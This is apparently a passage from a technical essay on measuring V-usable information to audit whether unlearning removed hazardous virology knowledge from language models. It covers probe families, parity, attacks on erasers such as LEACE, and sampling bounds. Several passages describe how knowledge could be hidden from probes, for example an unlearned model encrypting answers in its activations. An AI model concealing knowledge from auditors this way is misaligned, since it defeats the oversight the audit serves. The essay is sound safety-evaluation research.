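|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 0.01 or 0.99 only | 0.677 | 0.0145 | 0.663 |
| The same, plus all constants | 0.469 | 0.0145 | 0.454 |
| All predictors | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |

The first row is too high because the baseline is poor. In a family that can forecast only δ or 1 − δ, with δ below one half, each additional right answer saves log₂((1 − δ)/δ) bits, so

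I_V(X → Y) = (gain in accuracy) × log₂((1 − δ)/δ).

Here accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, and multiplying this gain by log₂ 99 = 6.63 gives 0.663 bits again. V-information in such a family is the accuracy gain multiplied by a constant. On balanced yes/no questions, an activation that predicts the answer perfectly would have 3.3 bits of V-information under the same family, although the answer contains only one bit.

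The problem disappears once V can make any fixed forecast. H_V(Y|∅) then stays at the entropy of the answers as V grows, and only H_V(Y|X) can fall. V-information therefore rises with V, up to the Shannon value. Xu and colleagues note that a predictive family can make any fixed forecast if its predictors end in a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. *LEACE* calls V-information a lower bound on mutual information, which is correct only because the paper assumes that V contains every constant predictor.

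An auditor can make a related mistake by enlarging only one side of the comparison. Suppose 60% of the answers are yes, and she trains ever larger probes on the activations but keeps a 50/50 forecast, which has a loss of 1 bit, as the baseline. A probe that learns only the 60% rate has a loss of 0.971 bits, so she reports 0.029 bits for activations unrelated to the answers, and the model exceeds her limit of 0.02. Xu and colleagues prove that any family without optional ignorance can produce this error, giving positive V-information for some independent X and Y.

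Results carry over more easily from a large family to a smaller one inside it. If V is contained in U and no predictor in U gets its loss below 0.98 bits, then no predictor in V does either, whatever constant predictors V contains. This is another reason to report H_V(Y|X) as well as the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

### Nineteen zeros and then a full bit

Even with all the constants in place, usable information can rise suddenly as the family grows. Parity shows that an auditor who measures zero for each of a series of growing families has no basis for expecting zero from the next one.

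Suppose the activation consists of k independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the answer is yes when their product is +1. With k = 2, this is the earlier example that no linear probe could solve. Let V_d be the family of predictors whose log-odds are a polynomial of degree at most d in the signs. A predictor converts log-odds z into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). V₁ is the log-linear family, and each family contains the one before.

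Every family of degree below k has exactly zero V-information. The square of a sign is 1, so any polynomial reduces to a constant plus a weighted sum of products of different signs. If the degree is below k, each product leaves out at least one sign. The omitted sign is equally likely to make the full product +1 or −1, whatever the others are, so the shorter product has a mean of zero among both the yes questions and the no questions. The equal-means theorem, applied to these products instead of the activations, then gives zero V-information.

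At degree k, the list gains the product of all k signs, which is the answer. A large weight on this product brings the loss close to zero, as it did with two signs, so the V-information is one full bit.

With k = 20, the auditor would find zero usable information with each of her first nineteen families. Predictors in the twentieth family extract all the information, though they have only one more adjustable weight than those in the nineteenth, which have 1,048,575.

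The number of weights is a poor guide as well. A neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 441 weights can compute the same parity. It adds up the signs, and since the sum takes only 21 different values, the hidden units can build a zigzag function of it that is positive for yes and negative for no. Neither this network family nor the nineteenth polynomial family contains the other. (Whether training would find the right weights is a separate matter.)

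On real activations, the number of checks soon becomes impractical. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, an auditor can compare the class means of every coordinate and perhaps of every pairwise product, but there are about 11.4 billion products of three different coordinates. If the answer were stored as the product of three coordinates' signs, the first two checks would miss it and only the third would detect it.

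Ordinary training probably does not store knowledge of virology as the parity of many signs. But unlearning by training against a probe rewards any change that puts the knowledge in a form that the probe cannot extract. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would satisfy it by encoding the forbidden label in a completely nonlinear way.

### What it takes to carry a bound over

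A bound on V does extend to U under one assumption: V must be able to match whatever U can do. Suppose that for every predictor in U, V contains one whose expected loss on the activations is at most e bits higher. Then H_V(Y|X) ≤ H_U(Y|X) + e. Since H_U(Y|∅) ≤ H_V(Y|∅) whenever U contains V, subtracting gives

I_U(X → Y) ≤ I_V(X → Y) + e.

If the V-information is 0.01 bits and e is 0.005 bits, the larger family can extract at most 0.015 bits. The proof doesn't require V to contain all the constants.

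The difficulty is in finding e, because its smallest valid value is the gap H_V(Y|X) − H_U(Y|X), which the auditor does not know. Training a few probes from U and finding that they do no better than V is weak evidence that the gap is small, because she may not have found the best predictor in U. To bound the gap, she needs a mathematical fact about the two families that doesn't depend on a search.

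For modest enlargements, e can be bounded. For yes/no answers, changing a predictor's log-odds by one unit changes its loss by at most 1.44 bits. If V can copy the log-odds of every predictor in U to within 0.005 on every activation, then e is at most 0.0072 bits. This could apply, for example, when U adds probes that differ from those in V only in having more precise weights.

A second fact concerns limits on the size of the weights. Let V contain the linear probes whose weight vector has at most a certain length, with no limit on the constant term, and let U allow vectors c times as long. Take any probe in U and form a new score from 1/c of its score and 1 − 1/c of the score of the best constant forecast. The new probe is in V. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so the new probe saves at least 1/c as many bits as the old one, and therefore

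I_U(X → Y) ≤ c · I_V(X → Y).

If probes under the limit get 0.002 bits, probes with weights five times as large get at most 0.01.

Facts of this kind don't help with parity. The best predictors of degree 20 have log-odds equal to w times the product of all the input signs, for a large w. Any polynomial of lower degree has zero correlation with that product, so its log-odds must differ from the best predictor's by at least w for some combination of signs. The gap e is the full bit of information in the parity.

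### Processing that stays inside the family

An extractor can also get beyond V by processing the activations first and then using a predictor from V. If t is the processing step and f the predictor, the combination f∘t applies t and then f. The closure lemma gives the condition under which this brings no advantage: if V contains f∘t for every f in V, then

I_V(t(X) → Y) ≤ I_V(X → Y).

If V contains f∘t for every f in V, processing the input with t cannot increase V-usable information. H_V(Y|t(X)) is the lowest loss among the predictors f∘t. These all belong to V, so H_V(Y|X), the lowest loss among everything in V, cannot be higher. V-usable information is the loss without input minus the loss with input, and the loss without input is the same in both cases, so t(X) has no more usable information about Y than X does. If V only matches each f∘t to within e bits, the same argument shows that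 processing adds at most e bits.

The lemma explains why Ravfogel and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about classifiers with two outputs and those with more than two. A classifier's output, such as a predicted profession, is a function t of the guarded activations.

Their positive result is for classifiers with two possible outputs. The family consists of predictors that compare a linear score with a threshold and then forecast δ or 1 − δ, like the family with two permitted forecasts above. The classifier also compares a linear score with a threshold, and its output shows only on which side the activation fell. A predictor given this output can forecast one gender in both cases, forecast the other in both cases, follow the output, or forecast the opposite. The first two are constants, and the other two are linear threshold rules on the activations. All four are in the family, so the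 lemma applies and the output provides no more usable information than the activations did.

The formula for such families makes this a theorem about accuracy. If no linear threshold rule on the activations can predict the gender much better than the base rate, no rule based on the classifier's output can either.

The theorem fails for ordinary log-linear probes. The earlier activation, which was always 0 for no and either 1 or −9 for yes, has a log-linear V-information of exactly zero, but a binary classifier that tests whether the number is above 0.5 gives 0.76 bits. Log-linear forecasts change smoothly with the activation and cannot reproduce this step, so the family isn't closed under this t.

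The distinction matters for the experiments on biographies, because RLACE guards against ordinary log-linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues rounded the predictions to two values only after training. For 15 pairs of professions, they also trained binary classifiers to reveal as much about gender as possible, and some information still leaked. They attributed this to RLACE generalizing imperfectly to new data. Leakage through a threshold could also have contributed, and their experiment would not separate the two causes.

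### Classifiers with more than two outputs

With more outputs, closure fails even for a classifier that looks entirely linear. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that linear boundaries divide the activation space into regions that each contain only one value of the label. For any η above zero, they then construct a log-linear classifier, with one category for each region, whose predicted category carries more than 1 − η bits about the label, however well the activations are guarded against log-linear probes.

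The construction gives each category a weight vector equal to the sum of the boundary directions, scaled by α, with a plus sign for each boundary whose positive side contains the category's region and a minus sign otherwise. For two signs, the boundaries are the axes, and the weight vectors are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). The activation (1, 1) then gets the scores 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the classifier assigns the first category a probability of 99.5%, and larger values of α bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. The category determines the product of the signs.

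For the parity of 20 signs, 21 categories are enough, one for each possible value of their sum s. The category with value a gets the score 2a·s − a². This score is linear in the activation and is highest when a equals s, so the predicted category is the sum, which determines the parity. Two log-linear steps, with a choice among 21 categories between them, thus extract a full bit, while polynomials up to degree 19 extract nothing.

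*LEACE* argues that if no classifier in V can predict a label from a set of activations better than a constant forecast, then a network that works from those activations can't use the label either, provided V is expressive enough relative to the network. The closure lemma makes this condition precise by requiring V to contain, or closely match, the network's remaining computation followed by whatever reads the result.

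### From one layer to the next

A linear probe on the output of a language model's layer is generally a nonlinear function of that layer's input, so it can extract information that a linear probe on the input cannot. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their product equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which a layer can compute with two ReLU units. If the next layer contains such units, a linear probe gets no information about the product before the layer and a full bit after it. A bound for linear probes at layer 10 therefore doesn't limit what they can read at layer 11.

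The auditor has a further problem because she recorded only the last token's vector. A layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's vector at layer 11 is not a function of its vector at layer 10 alone. Even the Shannon information can rise from zero to a full bit if the model holds the answer at an earlier token and moves it to the last token between these layers. Neither the data processing inequality nor the closure lemma applies unless X includes the activations for all tokens.

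An analyst can enlarge the family V to include the model's later layers. Let X be the activations of all tokens at layer 10, and let V contain the linear probes on the last token's vector at layer 10 and, for every later layer, the model's own computation from layer 10 up to that layer followed by a linear probe on the same token. The lowest loss over V is the lowest loss that a linear probe reaches at any of these layers, so the V-information is the highest linear V-information among them. If the class means of the last token's vector are equal at every layer from 10 onwards, the V-information is zero.

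The bound covers an extractor who reads one layer at a time while the model runs normally, but not one who reads several layers together, squares the activations before probing them, or changes the activations at layer 10 and lets the model continue.

### Attacks from another family

Xu and colleagues tested how well protection against one family holds up against another, using datasets from fairness research. The methods they examined train one network to turn a person's record into features while a second network, the discriminator, tries to predict a sensitive attribute from those features. Training penalizes the first network when the discriminator succeeds. Xu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, this amounts to minimizing V-information, where V is the set of functions the discriminator can represent.

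Xu and colleagues used three datasets, with gender, age, or a combination of the two as the sensitive attribute, and three families. Family A predicts with an average of the training labels, weighted by the distance between feature vectors, and has one adjustable parameter. Family B consists of two-layer neural networks and family C of three-layer ones. They trained features against each family and then attacked them with all three. For a given attacker, the features trained against that family usually leaked the least.

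In one case, training the features against family A spread the groups more evenly in a plot, as intended. An attacker from family B still reached an AUROC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance. If the two groups were equally common, that AUROC would imply at least 0.09 bits of V-information for any family that includes calibrated thresholds on the attacker's score, which is more than four times the auditor's limit.

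Families A and B are too different for monotonicity to connect them, so a low value for A did not imply a low value for B. By contrast, a three-layer network from C can closely approximate a two-layer network of similar width from B, so features with no information for C should have almost none for B. If attackers from B nevertheless do better on features trained against C than on features trained against B, the likely explanation is that training against C never brought the information for C near zero. That training only had to defeat its own discriminator, which need not be the best predictor in C.

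Kernel-based erasers have a similar weakness. According to *LEACE*, earlier researchers found that erasers fitted with one kernel did not protect well against predictors that used another.

He and colleagues attacked LEACE on embeddings from four image models (an embedding is the activation vector that a model produces for a picture). They used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and treated one attribute in each pair as the permitted task and the other as sensitive. They trained two attackers, logistic regression (a linear probe) and a small neural network, on erased embeddings of people whose photographs were not used to fit the eraser, and kept whichever did better on validation data.

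They also gave some attackers the task label along with the embedding. Among people with the same task label, the sensitive attribute remained detectable after LEACE for all four image models. The gap between this result and that of an ordinary audit, in which the attacker sees only the embedding, was larger when the task label and the sensitive attribute were more strongly associated.

One cause is enlarging the linear family to allow a separate probe for each task group, as with the virus and bacteria questions earlier. These probes can use two differences between means, one within each group, but LEACE deletes only one direction for a yes/no attribute. He et al. prove that if both differences are nonzero and do not point along the same line, LEACE leaves at least one of them in place, even when the task and the attribute are statistically independent.

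In the extreme case, enlarging the family would never reveal the leak. If the task label and the attribute are independent fair coin flips and the embedding shows only whether they agree, the attacker needs both the label and the embedding to recover the attribute, just as the earlier extractor needed one sign from the question and one from the activations.

The chest X-rays in the same paper come closer to what an auditor might face. In the 19,237 images, the diagnosis alone predicts whether there is a chest tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. An attacker who had only the LEACE-erased embeddings did worse. An auditor who compared the two scores would therefore have approved the release and missed the leak among patients with the same diagnosis.

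## How to choose the family

No single choice of V gives the auditor everything she wants. Her bound covers only the predictors in V, so V should contain the extractors she is worried about. It should also be closed under the processing those extractors would routinely do, such as rescaling the activations or running the model's next layer. She has to be able to find the lowest loss any predictor in V can reach, or prove that it is not far below her own probe's loss. And V must not be so rich that every model gets the same score, whether or not it knows any virology.

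The family V can be richer when the subject contains more independent facts. Suppose the answers to N questions are coin flips that the model has never seen. A fixed predictor that gives the right answer to question i a probability of pᵢ saves 1 + log₂ pᵢ bits compared with a 50/50 forecast, so its total saving is the base-2 logarithm of the product of all the numbers 2pᵢ. Each 2pᵢ averages 1 over the coin flips, because the forecasts for yes and no add up to 1. The product therefore also averages 1, and the predictor saves s bits or more with probability at most 2^(−s). If b bits are enough to write down any predictor in V, there are at most 2^b predictors, and the chance that at least one of them saves b + 10 bits or more is below one in a thousand. Unless that happens, memorised answers add at most (b + 10)/N bits to the V-information.

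A linear probe on 4,096 numbers with 16-bit weights takes 65,552 bits to write down, so about 3.3 million questions would guarantee that memorisation adds less than 0.02 bits per question. This guarantee is loose. With many questions, a linear probe memorises roughly half a nat per weight, so about 150,000 questions are enough. A network with a billion such weights takes 16 billion bits, and the same guarantee would need 800 billion independent facts. No subject has that many, and a network of that size could store every answer in virology.

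### Linear probes and the case for stronger ones

Linear probes do well on two of these requirements. Their log loss is a convex function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and they memorise little. The family is also closed under any linear transformation of the activations, but it excludes every extractor who trains even a small neural network.

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the best-performing probe because its loss comes closest to the true conditional entropy. They held that, in information-theoretic terms, there is no difference between a probe "learning the task" and revealing what the activations encode, so they saw no reason to avoid strong probes. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people learn words by memorising them.

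Their experiments show how hard it is to find the best probe. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the best on validation data. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations determine the word, so they must hold at least as much Shannon information about its part of speech as fastText does. Yet in six of the eleven languages the estimated information was lower for BERT. In Turkish the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so the best of 50 probes missed the optimum by about 0.13 bits or more, over six times the auditor's limit.

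Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that perfect probes would find as much information in the activations as in the sentence itself, and so would measure a property of language rather than of the model. They asked researchers to define "ease of extraction" instead, and noted in a footnote that the theory of Xu and colleagues might already provide a definition. A reply, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), recommended choosing probes with a randomised control and not by their loss alone.

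The case for strong probes is better in an audit than in linguistics, as long as the purpose is to find leaks. A linguist wants to know what the model encodes, so a probe that learns the task itself can mislead her, whereas an auditor wants to know what an extractor can get. If a probe trained on some virology questions can read off the answers to questions about other facts, it has found a leak, however complex the probe is. When strong probes find nothing, the Turkish result is a reason for caution.

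### The network's own components

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes a family that depends on the model. To measure how much information a component could use, the researchers give the probe exactly that component's architecture. At the last layer this is linear probing, because a standard language model applies a linear map and a softmax there.

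One family is modeled on attention heads, the only components of a transformer that take input from several tokens at once. A head multiplies one word's activation by a matrix Q and another's by a matrix K, then computes a weight for the pair from the results. The probe uses these weights to predict the sentence's syntax tree. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its edges, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. V contains one such probe for every choice of K and Q.

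English sentences held an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees. The attention probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's seventh layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's seventh and 25.5 from RoBERTa's ninth, but it did much worse on an untrained network. Earlier probes in effect required the key and query matrices, K and Q, to be equal, and with that restriction the most any probe extracted was 23 bits. When the experimenters used BERT's own trained heads instead of fitting new ones, no head produced weights that resembled a syntax tree. So the family measures what a component could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract.

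This family suits an audit where the attacker retrains one part of the model and keeps the rest fixed. It is closed under a linear map applied to every token, because K and Q can absorb the map. It excludes attackers who attach some other network. Nobody can compute the family's lowest loss exactly, so the experimenters approximated it with a trained probe.

Almudévar and Ortega build a related family from a fixed piece of a network and a set of permitted maps into it. An auditor could allow all affine maps from the unlearned model's activations into the later layers of the original model. This family is closed under affine processing, since composing two affine maps gives another affine map. But the original model's later layers may store virology facts, so a correct answer would not show that the unlearned activations contained the facts needed to produce it.

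### Language models as extractors

A well-funded attacker would probably fine-tune a language model to read the activations, like the decoders in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Zhang and colleagues use language models such as T5 and Llama-2 as V, but give them text as input instead of activations. A language model can output a sequence of tokens, so an auditor could ask for the steps of a procedure as well as yes-or-no answers.

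A family of large neural networks contains most of the extractors she might fear, and a large network can imitate most simple processing of its input. But the family is too rich by the count above, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot necessarily find its best predictor.

The extractor's architecture determines V as a set of functions, but pretraining sets the starting weights, which affect the function that training finds. If the extractor's own training texts covered virology, it may recognise the question in the activations and answer from memory, and the auditor would wrongly attribute that knowledge to the audited model. Comparing the extractor with a baseline that gets only the question's text, as in conditional V-information, removes most of this effect. The extractor's own knowledge shouldn't count because an attacker who already has a model that can answer the question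 doesn't need the audited one.

### Extractors with few known answers

People who want hazardous knowledge from a model usually don't have thousands of correct answers to train on. This suggests limiting the number of labelled examples instead of the probe's architecture. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how quickly a probe learns by the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations.

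In their online code, both parties agree on a probe, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with no model, which takes log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its forecasts to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until t_S = n, the last label. The total length is

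L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose the auditor sends her 2,000 answers in blocks that end at answers 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The first block takes 125 bits, one per answer. If the average loss on the later blocks is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 bits per answer (invented figures), they add 112.5, 175, 250 and 400 bits, for a total of 1,062.5. This saves about 0.47 bits per question compared with sending every answer at one bit each. On average, the saving cannot exceed the V-information for the probe's family, because no trained probe has a lower expected loss than the best predictor in the family.

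Voita and Titov tested the code on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task with random tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, and layer 0 is ELMo's input word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
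| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed many more examples to learn the random tags, so their code was longer. The results barely changed across ten probe sizes. A second method, which also counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave results that agreed with those of the online code.

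If the auditor fixes the learning procedure and allows 200 labelled answers, she doesn't have to find an optimum. She can run this extractor on many random sets of 200 answers and measure its average loss on new questions. But the result gives little information about an extractor that uses a better procedure, or one that first trains on thousands of harmless questions and then needs almost no examples from virology.

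### A representation made for one reader

In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) let the user of a representation choose the predictive family V and the task. An encoder then produces the representation that works best for that family and task. In the older information bottleneck method, the best representation has as much Shannon information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else. Dubois and colleagues replace both quantities with the information that the user's predictors can extract.

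A representation is V-sufficient if it has the highest achievable V-information about the label. A V-sufficient representation is also V-minimal if, when examples that share a label are given arbitrary new labels, its average V-information about the new labels is as low as possible. For example, an encoder might place the yes questions at 1 and 3 on a line and the no questions at −1 and −2. A linear probe can then predict the right answers, but it can also tell the two yes questions apart. If the encoder moves both yes questions to 1 and both no questions to −1, the probe still predicts every answer but can no longer distinguish questions that share an answer.

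Dubois and colleagues prove that, when the input determines the label, every predictor in V with the lowest training loss on a V-minimal, V-sufficient representation also has the lowest possible loss on new data. Across 562 trained networks, the degree of V-minimality correlated strongly with how well the network generalised.

The arbitrary labels could help the auditor judge whether V is too rich. If V can predict them from the activations, then V can distinguish individual questions and could look up their answers. But a language model has to distinguish questions to respond to them, so its activations will never be minimal for a strong family. The game also assumes a cooperative reader. In the paper, the user tells the encoder which family she will use, but an attacker has no reason to tell the developer.

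### All circuits up to a given size

To avoid guessing the attacker's method, the auditor could restrict the family only by the amount of computation its forecasters use. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Let V_s contain every forecaster that a circuit with at most s gates can compute. Any program that runs for a limited time on inputs of fixed length has an equivalent circuit, so V_s includes every extraction method that needs at most s gates.

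V_s is also nearly closed under processing. If a step t takes r gates, following it with a predictor from V_s gives a circuit of at most s + r gates, so

I_{V_s}(t(X) → Y) ≤ I_{V_{s+r}}(X → Y),

provided that both families can make the same constant forecasts. Against a budget of a trillion gates, a step that takes a billion hardly matters.

The family is very rich, however. Even a linear probe on 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes millions of gates. A circuit with 10 million gates takes about 500 million bits to write down (about 50 per gate, for its type and two inputs), so the counting argument would need 25 billion independent questions to rule out 0.02 bits of memorisation per question.

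Cryptographers have measured uncertainty relative to such families for decades. *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility* (Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin, 2007) studies how random a quantity looks to an observer who has limited computing power and some related information. One of its examples is Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which two parties publish gˣ and gʸ and share the secret gˣʸ. As with the RSA ciphertext, the published values determine the secret, but it should look random to such an observer.

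Their paper uses three measures of this apparent randomness:

- A quantity has HILL entropy of at least k bits if no circuit of size s can distinguish it, except with a small advantage ε, from something that truly has k bits of min-entropy. (Min-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the most likely value.)
- It has Yao entropy of at least k bits if no circuits of total size s can compress it below k bits and restore it, except with small probability.
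- It has unpredictability entropy of k bits if no such circuit can guess it with probability above 2^(−k).

HILL entropy and Yao entropy can differ greatly. Hsiao and colleagues construct a long string from a short random seed of n bits and attach a proof that it came from such a seed. Anyone can check the proof and so distinguish the string from a random one, which keeps its HILL entropy below 3n + 1 bits. But nobody can efficiently compress the string, so its Yao entropy is at least its length. The result assumes that it is infeasible to decide which numbers are squares modulo a product of two large primes.

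Min-entropy also has to be averaged carefully when the observer has side information. Suppose half of the activations determine a secret completely and the other half leave 100 bits of min-entropy. An extractor would be right more than half the time, although the average of 50 bits suggests a success rate of 2^(−50). Hsiao and colleagues therefore average the guessing probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives about 1 bit. V-entropy averages the logarithms, which is one reason why V-information can be small even when the answers to a few questions leak completely.

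### The link to V-entropy

A theorem of Vadhan and Zheng connects the family of circuits to V-entropy. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, restate it for answers that are not too long. Two conditions are equivalent, up to negligible terms:

- Every efficient forecaster has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least k bits from the true distribution of the answers given the activations.
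- There is an imitation Z of the answers that no efficient circuit can distinguish from the real ones, even with the activations at hand, and Z has k more bits of Shannon entropy given the activations than the real answers do.

"Efficient" here means that the circuit's size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A forecaster's expected log loss is H(Y|X) plus its expected divergence from the true conditional distribution. The largest k that works is therefore the smallest divergence an efficient forecaster can reach, which is H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X), where V is the family of efficient circuits. If the activations determine the answers, H(Y|X) is zero. A V-information of 0.02 bits on balanced yes/no questions then means that, to every efficient circuit, the answers look like coin tosses with 0.98 bits of entropy given the activations. This is close to what a regulator would want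 "the knowledge is gone" to mean.

Hu and Vadhan's proof uses ideas from research on fair prediction. A forecaster is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the true frequencies within every group that a given class of circuits can pick out. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) uses such forecasters to study entropies defined relative to a class of circuits. The multicalibration theorem gives a function P that sorts the activations into cells. Within each cell, no circuit of a given size can distinguish the answers from ones drawn independently of the activations, so the best forecast for circuits of that size is the share of yes answers in the cell.

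P has to be larger than the circuits it fools, and for answers of ℓ bits its size grows exponentially in 2^ℓ. Hu and Vadhan prove that multicalibration cannot avoid this growth, but that a weaker pair of conditions is enough for the entropy results and requires only polynomial growth in 2^ℓ. The difference hardly matters for yes/no answers. The obstacle for an auditor is knowing that no circuit of the given size can find a remaining pattern inside the cells, which is the kind of absence she was trying to establish.

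### Why a trained probe cannot settle it

A trained probe is one member of V_s, and its failure is very weak evidence about the others. Suppose the unlearning procedure has trained a model to encrypt each answer with a fixed secret key before writing it into its activations. Every probe the auditor trains will give an estimate of zero unless the training happens to break the cipher. But V_s contains a small circuit with the key built in, so the V-information is a full bit. This matters in practice because the model needs the key to encrypt the answers, and an attacker might find it in the weights.

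To prove that no efficient circuit can extract the answers, the auditor needs to know why none can. One possible reason is that the answers are independent of the activations, which she can know when an experimenter invents random facts and never shows them to the model. The counting argument then bounds the V-information of every circuit too small to store the facts, with no unproven assumption.

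The other possible reason is that the activations determine the answers but recovering them takes too much computation. Nobody can currently prove, without an unproven assumption, that no efficient circuit can recover them. Suppose a fast program can turn random bits into pairs of activations and answers. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, an extractor could take an activation, quickly find random bits that produce it, and run the program on them to get the answer. An unconditional proof that no efficient extractor exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which has been open for over fifty years.

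Unlearning provides neither reason. The model did learn from the hazardous texts, so independence is in doubt, and ordinary unlearning, unlike encryption, does not rest on a problem that experts believe to be hard. Any claim also has to include the size limit, because computational entropy can fall as the adversary becomes more powerful (*Condensed Unpredictability*, 2015).

### Simple or rich

The claim an auditor can honestly make after a model passes at 0.02 bits depends heavily on the family. The best argument for a simple family is that she can prove something about it, but attackers will not restrict themselves to linear probes, which is the best argument for a rich one. Xu and colleagues describe the same tension in statistical terms, noting that a complex family can overfit and an overly simple one may miss the relation between X and Y.

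| Family | Claim after a pass |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | No weighted sum of these activations, however well trained, cuts the loss by more than 0.02 bits per question. |
| One component of the model | Retraining this component, with the methods tried, did not recover the answers. |
| Strongest available probe, or a fine-tuned language model | The best attack within a stated budget failed. |
| A fixed learner with 200 known answers | This learner, with this many examples, gains at most 0.02 bits on average. |
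| Circuits with up to s gates | No computation of this size extracts more, if the answers are independent of the activations or a stated hardness assumption holds. |

The auditor could establish bounds by measurement only for linear probes and the fixed learner, and both bounds need a margin for sampling error. The claims about stronger probes are reports of failed attacks. Such attacks are worth trying, since a single success would refute the developer's claim, but a certificate should not present their failure as an upper bound.

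A probe that is linear in a long, fixed list of features still has a convex loss, so the auditor can find its optimum, and the features can be as nonlinear as she likes. They could include the activations of every later layer, products of coordinates, or the outputs of a network she trained on harmless subjects to detect right answers. Each added feature enlarges the family and raises the number of questions she needs. This kind of family would probably serve her better than either plain linear probes or a large network, as long as she fixes the list before she sees the answers she will use for the bound.

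## From a probe's score to an upper bound

Suppose the auditor fits a probe on 1,000 of her virology questions, tests it on the other 1,000 and measures an average loss of 0.99 bits. Without the activations the loss is 1 bit, so the probe saves 0.01 bits per question, half her limit of 0.02. She can't conclude that the model passes, because V may contain a better probe. Apart from sampling noise in the test, the saving is only a lower bound on the V-information, which could be anywhere from about 0.01 bits to the full 1 bit.

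Goel and colleagues train logistic probes to estimate how much a model's activations still reveal after unlearning. They describe the estimate as a lower bound, and rightly treat a high value as a warning. They also suggest that residual knowledge close to zero could certify unlearning. That would be right for the true residual knowledge, but not for their estimate, because the true value can be much higher than a lower bound. They also cite a form of Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for a probe. For a yes/no label, this minimum is (H(Y) − I − log 2)/log 2, which is never above zero, so it doesn't rule out even a perfect probe.

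A trained probe's expected loss is higher than H_V(Y|X) for two reasons. Training may stop before it finds the best weights for the training questions, which is the optimisation gap. The best weights for 1,000 training questions are also not the best for the whole population, which is the sampling gap. A better optimiser shrinks only the optimisation gap, and more training questions shrink only the sampling gap.

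### What the sampling theorem guarantees

Estimating V-information means estimating an expected loss, as Dubois and colleagues point out, so the standard tools of learning theory apply. The main theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns the empirical V-information, Î_V, which treats the N sampled questions as the whole population. It is the lowest average loss that V reaches on the sample without the activations, minus the lowest it reaches with them. Suppose that every predictor in V gives every answer a log-probability between −B and B. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

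|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) describes as measuring how well a class of functions can correlate with random signs. If we flip a coin for every question in the sample and find the predictor in V whose log-probabilities best match the flips, R_N is the expected strength of that match. Like Hewitt and Liang's control task, it shows how well the family fits noise. The second term allows for an unlucky sample.

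The proof bounds the largest difference, over all predictors in V, between average loss on the sample and expected loss. Replacing one question changes this difference by at most 2B/N, so by McDiarmid's inequality it stays close to its mean with high probability. To bound the mean, Xu and colleagues compare the sample with a hypothetical second sample from the same population. Swapping a question with its counterpart in the second sample doesn't change the mean, so random signs can decide the swaps, and the mean is at most 2R_N. The losses with and without the activations each contribute one such term.

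Xu and colleagues work this out for linear regression with Gaussian forecasts of variance 1. The inputs have length at most k_x, the outputs at most k_y, and the matrix of weights has norm at most 1. With M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π, they bound R_N by M/(2√N) and B by M. Putting both into the theorem gives a margin of

(M/(2√N)) · (4 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))).

The printed corollary has 1 instead of the first 4, apparently by mistake, since the theorem multiplies R_N by 4. If inputs and outputs have length at most 1, M is 5.84. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.05.

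| Samples | Margin, corrected | Margin, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 nats | 0.31 nats |
| 10 million | 0.013 nats | 0.010 nats |
| 16 million | 0.010 nats | 0.008 nats |

Outputs of length at most 1 have a variance of at most 1, so no regression in this family can reduce the log loss by more than 0.5 nats. With 10,000 samples, the margin is four fifths of that maximum.

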